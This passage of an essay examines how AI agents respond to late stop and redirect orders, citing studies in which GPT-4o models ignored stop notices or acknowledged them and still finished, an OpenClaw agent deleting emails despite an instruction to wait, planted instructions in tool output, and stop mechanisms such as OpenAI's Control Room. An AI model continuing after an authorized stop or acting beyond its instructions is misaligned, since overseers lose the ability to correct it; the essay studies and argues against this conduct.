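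Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, did not stop in any of 40 trials. When the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, they never mentioned it. When it appeared as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the task. In a follow-up with the notice in the command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials.

A model has some reason to ignore a stop notice in a command's output, because attackers can plant false instructions there. It is harder to defend a model that acknowledges a stop request in the conversation and then finishes the task. In a further test with six models, the program running the model watched for the notice and ended the loop itself. This stopped all 120 runs, while the models stopped by themselves in only 28 of 120. The program succeeded every time because it never gave the model a chance to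 continue, which is the reason to put the stop in the program.

Changing an agent's instructions is harder than stopping it, because the agent has to work out which earlier steps are still valid. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested six models from 2025 on 165 web tasks. A simulated user added, corrected or withdrew part of the request about 60 percent of the way through. When the user added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 91 of the 165 tasks, compared with 22 when it never received the addition. The comparison doesn't show how many it would have completed with the full request from the start, so some failures may be due to the difficulty of the tasks rather than the interruption.

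In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. The agent could fail by acknowledging the change but leaving the old starting point in the map's form, then reporting times for the wrong journey. A successful agent went back, updated the form and recalculated the route.

A correction can also arrive while the model is still reasoning, before it has acted. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics and programming problems, mostly with models that anyone can download. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when new information came late. The models' reasoning often expressed doubt about the correction and continued with the original problem. Adding a short statement that the user had verified the change fixed this on two easier sets of mathematics problems, but not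 on harder ones. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and demanded an answer, some models continued reasoning inside the answer, sometimes making it ten times longer.

Newer models may do better on all of these tests. But a user can't tell from a model's general ability whether it will stop, and results vary too much between models to assume it will.

### What a good stop requires

The stop command needs a channel outside the conversation that works from wherever the user is. It should immediately block new tool calls, including those of any other agents working on the same task, and stay in force if the program restarts. OpenClaw now resumes some interrupted tasks after a restart, which is useful after a crash but dangerous if the user stopped the task deliberately.

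Fast, irreversible actions need a check before they start, as the PocketOS case shows. The program could require approval for deletions, or move files to a trash folder and empty it a week later. The delay gives people time to notice a mistake and avoids constant approval requests, which they may start to grant out of habit.

The program should also keep a record, outside the conversation, of what it has requested, what has succeeded and what is still uncertain. Suppose it sends a payment to a supplier and someone interrupts the program before the bank replies. The payment may or may not have gone through. Sending it again could pay the supplier twice, so the program has to check with the bank first.

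With such a record, someone can undo the finished steps, usually in reverse order. Some steps can't be undone, only compensated for. An agent can't unsend an email, but it can send a correction. It can cancel a hotel booking, though the hotel may keep a fee. It is best to prepare these corrective steps before the task begins, because the interruption may shut down the agent that would otherwise work them out.

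Munirathinam's proposed stopping rules allow an agent to take only the smallest step needed to reach a safe state, and then require it to report what it has done. This resembles the controlled stop of a factory machine. The rules also forbid the agent from treating an unfinished task as a reason to continue.

### A database migration stopped at step three

Suppose an agent is moving the addresses of an online shop's one million customers into a new database table. The plan has five steps.

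| Step | Situation if the stop comes during this step | How to undo the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the database | Nothing has changed | Delete the partial backup |
| 2. Create the new table | The shop isn't using the new table | Delete it |
| 3. Copy the addresses | The shop still uses the old addresses, which are complete | Delete the new table |
| 4. Switch the shop to the new table | Some new addresses may exist only in the new table | Copy them back, then switch the shop back |
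| 5. Delete the old addresses | The shop depends on the new table | Rebuild the old addresses from the new table and the backup |

The agent copies the addresses in batches of 10,000. Someone presses stop during step 3, when it has copied 600,000 and another batch is under way. The program blocks further batches. The database saves each batch completely or not at all, so the program can safely let the current one finish. The program then counts the rows in the new table, because the batch may have succeeded even if the confirmation never arrived.

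The agent reports that it has copied 610,000 addresses, that the shop is still using the originals, and that steps 4 and 5 have not begun. The shop keeps working, so nobody has to decide in a hurry whether to resume the task or delete the new table. If the agent resumes the next day, it also has to recopy any addresses customers have changed since.

If the agent had deleted each old address as soon as it copied it, neither table would be complete after 600,000 addresses, and the shop couldn't find most of its customers' addresses. At 10,000 addresses a second, finishing would take 40 seconds and moving everything back would take 60. Finishing seems better, unless the person pressed stop because the agent was cutting off apartment numbers, in which case finishing would damage the other 400,000 addresses too. The program could pause new orders while the person explains the problem, but the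 original plan avoids this choice by deleting the old addresses last.

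## How far should an AI agent defer to a late intervention?

An AI agent should nearly always stop when someone with authority over its task tells it to, even if it estimates that stopping will do harm. A command to do something different deserves more scrutiny, because carrying it out can do damage that stopping would not. AI companies' published rules for their models roughly follow this distinction, but they are harder to apply when stopping is itself dangerous, as it can be halfway through a task.

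### What the rules require when a person says stop

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a description of how they should behave. It tells Claude not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on AI, such as by ordering it to stop an action. This applies even when Claude is confident in its reasoning. The rule doesn't oblige Claude to do whatever an individual user wants.

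OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the new version requires GPT models to cooperate with authorized people who want to monitor, correct, replace or stop them, and to follow instructions to pause or abandon a task. A model that disagrees should raise its concern through a proper channel if there is one, but it must not hide relevant information, obstruct the correction or evade monitoring. The rule is at the "root" level, so no instruction in a conversation can cancel it. The August version already told models not to make avoiding shutdown a goal, but had no separate rule on cooperating with oversight.

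Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

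Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of whole high-risk systems, not only their models. These include systems that help control an electricity supply or screen job applicants. The people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The article has no rule for cases where the system's assessment differs from the overseer's, but it does address the risk that the overseer will trust the system too much. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, they will not cover many office and coding agents.

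A written rule does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude. The OpenClaw agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails also had a clear instruction to wait. So people still need a stop command that works whatever the model does.

### When a person redirects the task

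A redirect combines a stop with a new task. Suppose an agent is about to pay a supplier's invoice when it receives a message in a manager's name: "Pay it into this other account instead." The agent can hold the original payment at once, but it should verify the message before sending money to the new account, because the message may come from a thief.

In ordinary disagreements, Anthropic's constitution favors the person. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. Claude can also decline all or part of a task, as long as it makes clear that it isn't helping. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz quotes a passage that calls this the stance of a "transparent conscientious objector". Under these rules, an agent can refuse to begin new work but can't resist an authorized order to stop.

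OpenAI wants its models to consider what a person would want on reflection without making the decision for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the example of someone about to send an angry email. The model can point out that the person might regret it, but may not treat a decision it predicts they will make as one they have already made.

日本時事新聞 reports another example from the Model Spec, in which the same person gives two conflicting instructions. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. The model would break the rules by ordering the cake without comment or by flatly refusing. It should ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would rather wait. An agent can respond the same way to a redirect that contradicts an earlier instruction, provided the delay does no harm. If it is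 told to stop, however, it should pause before asking anything.

Anthropic and OpenAI both encourage models to raise problems early. Anthropic's constitution says a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. OpenAI's Model Spec requires explicit permission before a model causes side effects much larger than the request implies. In October, OpenAI moved that rule from the root level to the user level, so a user can now waive it. The new version also tells models to treat side effects as real even if a task looks like a test.

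The timing of an agent's objection matters. If the agent objects before starting a task, everything stays as it was, but if it quits halfway because of its own doubts, it may leave someone else with a broken system to repair.

### The case for obeying every legitimate stop

An agent's confidence is hard for others to check, and the agent may be no better at checking it. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that automation can't reliably detect when its picture of the world is wrong, so someone else has to notice. One of their examples is a self-driving car that detects obstacles on a clear road because its sensors are covered in mud.

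Obeying a mistaken stop also usually does less harm than refusing a correct one. Obeying may waste an hour, while refusing may let an agent finish deleting a company's records. If refusing a correct stop does 20 times as much harm, an agent should refuse only when the chance that the stop is wrong exceeds 20/21, about 95 percent. An overconfident agent would overestimate that chance and refuse too often.

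Askell and colleagues add that training is imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken views that people need to find and correct. An exception for agents that are sure they are right would also cover agents that are sure but wrong. Attackers could also try to exploit the exception by persuading an agent that stopping would be harmful. The constitution generally favors good judgment over fixed rules, except where errors are severe, judgment may be unreliable, or people could exploit flexibility. All three conditions can apply to an order to stop.

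OpenAI has a related reason for making its models follow a chain of command. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. A model that pursued it independently could refuse to stop whenever it calculated that continuing would help more people.

### The doctor and the power grid

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) illustrates deference with a doctor and a patient. The patient is bedridden but alert, and the doctor is confident that an anesthetic would help him sleep. The law requires his consent, and she expects him to refuse. She should ask him anyway and accept his answer, instead of slipping the drug in with his other medicine.

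The example shows that someone can know more and still have no right to decide. But the doctor asks before she gives the drug, and the consequences mainly affect the patient. A patient who withdrew consent during an operation would be a closer match for a late intervention. The surgeon should then abandon the planned treatment, but would still have to close the wound.

Critch and Krueger also describe a case where deference could be catastrophic. If an AI system that manages a city's electrical grid let a single person decide to shut it down, many people could suffer or die. The person might be mistaken, malicious or acting under threat, and the people who lost their electricity would have had no say.

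One reply is that shutting down the AI is different from shutting down the grid. If human operators are ready to take over, they can stop the AI and keep the electricity on. Cutting off the electricity is a new command, and the system could require a second authorized person to approve it.

Critch and Krueger's discussion of shutdown supports this reply. They point out that a system controlling a car or an aircraft can't safely stop controlling it abruptly, and suggest treating shutdown as a handoff, where the system enters a state from which a human can proceed safely. A grid system might hold the power stations at their current output and show the operators which changes it was about to make. Critch and Krueger compare this to the written instructions a company keeps so that colleagues can cover for an employee who falls ill. They caution that a method for handing over to one person may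 fail when several people have to coordinate, as air traffic controllers would.

The reply is weaker if nobody can take over in time. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second, and operators who have not run it by hand for years may be out of practice. The AI might then have to keep working for several minutes after someone ordered it to stop. This would be an exception to immediate obedience, but designers could set its length in advance and train staff for the handover, without letting the AI decide during an emergency whether the order counted.

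### Which lessons carry over from aircraft and cars?

The case for a separate stop command also applies to AI agents. At Nagoya, the autopilot did not treat the pilot's push on the column as an order to stop. Software that has to work out what a person means can misread an intervention in the same way. A dedicated stop command has one meaning, and the person can give new instructions once the agent has paused.

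Designers can also set the exceptions in advance, as airlines do when they calculate V1 before takeoff. An agent's operator can list the steps that must run to completion, such as rewriting the software that starts a server, and set a maximum time for each. The agent should not be able to add to the list during the task. If a step exceeds its time limit, a separate program should cut the agent off, as the timer in a motor controller does.

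Letting the person insist needs more adaptation for an AI agent. A driver can push through a stiff steering wheel while the car is still moving, but an agent can pause, explain what stopping will leave unfinished and ask the person to confirm. If they confirm, the agent abandons the task. The confirmation is useful evidence only if the person has read the explanation, because otherwise they may know no more than when they first typed "stop".

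An explanation can also be too forceful. Jalaeian and colleagues rank the ways a machine can intervene from least to most assertive: displaying information, recommending an action, demanding an acknowledgment, blocking the person's work, and taking control. They advise designers to use assertive interventions sparingly, because a forceful message that is wrong can make people perform much worse. A one-line warning is enough for most stops, but requiring an acknowledgment makes sense if stopping would leave a hospital's records half converted.

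The override also has to be quick, and people have to know that it exists. Boeing's failure to tell pilots about MCAS before the Lion Air crash shows what can happen when people aren't informed. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the output of models across the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That is fast enough for most long tasks, but an agent that copied 10,000 addresses a second, as in the database example, could copy another 350,000 in that time.

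Control Room also stops the models if Control Room itself fails. This is a sensible default for research, where stopping a model rarely endangers anyone. It would be a bad default for a system running the power grid, so each kind of agent needs its own safe state.

### Where does the comparison fail?

Engineers know from calculations and flight tests roughly where an A320 stalls and how much load its wings can carry. An agent that writes code, sends emails and moves money has no comparable set of known limits. Deleting 10,000 files may be routine in one folder and disastrous in another. If an agent refused to stop on safety grounds, it would be relying on a limit that nobody had measured. Hard protection is therefore much more difficult to justify for an agent than for an airliner.

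An agent may also be unable to tell reliably who is giving an order. Commands in an airliner almost always come from a pilot behind a locked door, but an agent may find the word "stop" in a chat message, an email or a web page. It should ignore a redirect from an unverified source. If a stop seems to come from a colleague, the agent can usually pause and check, because a short pause rarely does much harm. But it should not treat text in the web pages and documents it reads as an order, because an attacker could then halt a business's agents by publishing the word "stop".

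The people an agent works for may disagree with each other. OpenAI's chain of command ranks OpenAI's rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's above a user's, but it does not settle a dispute between two colleagues with the same role. A workable rule is that either colleague can stop the agent, but only the person responsible for the task can restart it. An overcautious colleague can then easily hold up the work, but the two can resolve that between themselves while the agent waits.

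The difference that helps most is that an agent often has time to ask. Critch and Krueger discuss Electric Elves, a system that researchers at the University of Southern California used for six months to schedule meetings and order meals. Its model of when to hand a decision to someone else weighed four things:

- how good each party's decision was likely to be
- how likely a person was to respond by a given time
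- the cost of delay
- the costs and benefits of changing the arrangements, for example by postponing a meeting to allow more time

The same factors apply after a late intervention. If a manager usually replies within two minutes and a paused task can wait an hour, the agent gains almost nothing by guessing what the manager meant instead of asking, whereas a car about to hit something has no time to ask.

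An agent has time to ask only if it pauses first. Critch and Krueger quote a warning from 1960 by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought machines would be dangerous partly because they work so much faster than people. In the two minutes before the manager replies, an agent that kept going could take hundreds of actions.

### A tired administrator and a half-finished update

Suppose a clinic's appointment system runs on 12 servers, and an agent is updating them overnight to close a security flaw. It takes each server out of service, installs the update, checks that the server works and puts it back. By 2:40 a.m., it has finished seven servers and is working on the eighth. The administrator on duty, who has been awake for 19 hours, types, "Abandon the update."

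The agent leaves the remaining four servers alone. It is rewriting the startup software on the eighth. This takes up to 90 seconds, and stopping partway could leave the server unable to start. The clinic had listed this step beforehand as one that has to finish, so the agent completes it, leaves that server out of service and stops. The other 11 keep the appointment system running.

The agent then reports that seven servers have the update, four still have the flaw and one is out of service. "Abandon" could mean several things, so the agent asks which one the administrator meant.

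| What the administrator may want | Stop or new command? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything as it is | Stop | Stay stopped, and point out that four servers still have the flaw |
| Finish in the morning | Stop now, new command later | Stay stopped, and check for changes before resuming |
| Put the old software back on every server | New command | Explain that this reopens the flaw, and ask for the approval the clinic requires |
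| Take the four old servers offline | New command | Check that the others can handle the load, then do it |

Tiredness makes a mistake more likely, but the administrator may still be right to stop the update. They may have noticed that the updated servers are losing appointments, which the agent's check would miss because it tests only whether the web pages load. Suppose that finishing a faulty update would cost the clinic $200,000. Stopping would leave four servers unprotected for the six hours until morning, with a 2 percent chance of a $500,000 break-in that finishing would prevent. The expected loss from stopping is then $10,000, so stopping is better if the update has more than a 5 percent chance of being faulty. The agent should therefore obey even if the administrator is wrong about such faults nine times out of ten, because that still leaves a 10 percent chance that the update is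 faulty.

If attackers are already exploiting the flaw and the chance of a break-in by morning rises to 60 percent, the expected loss from stopping until then is $300,000. That is more than a faulty update would cost, so finishing would be better even if the administrator were right about the fault.

The case for an exception is about as strong here as it gets, but the agent still has little reason to refuse. If the risk is the same at every moment of the night, pausing for five minutes costs only about $6,000 on average. In that time, the agent can tell the administrator about the attacks and alert the security manager on call, if the clinic has set up that channel. The administrator can get a second opinion, unlike a driver who pulls the wheel toward a van.

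If the administrator reads the explanation and still wants it to stop, the agent should stay stopped even though its own estimate favors finishing. The clinic accepts the resulting risk of a break-in so that it can stop the agent when the agent's estimate is wrong, and it can reduce that risk by always having a rested colleague on call.

An order to restore the old software is different because it would make seven protected servers vulnerable again. The agent may openly decline and leave the servers as they are until the security manager decides. It should not lock out the administrator, who can still restore the old software by hand and may know something that neither the agent nor the manager knows.

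The agent could have asked most of these questions the previous afternoon, when the administrator was awake and no server was half updated. It could have asked who was allowed to stop the update, whether "abandon" should ever mean restoring the old software, and whom to call if they disagreed at 2:40 in the morning.
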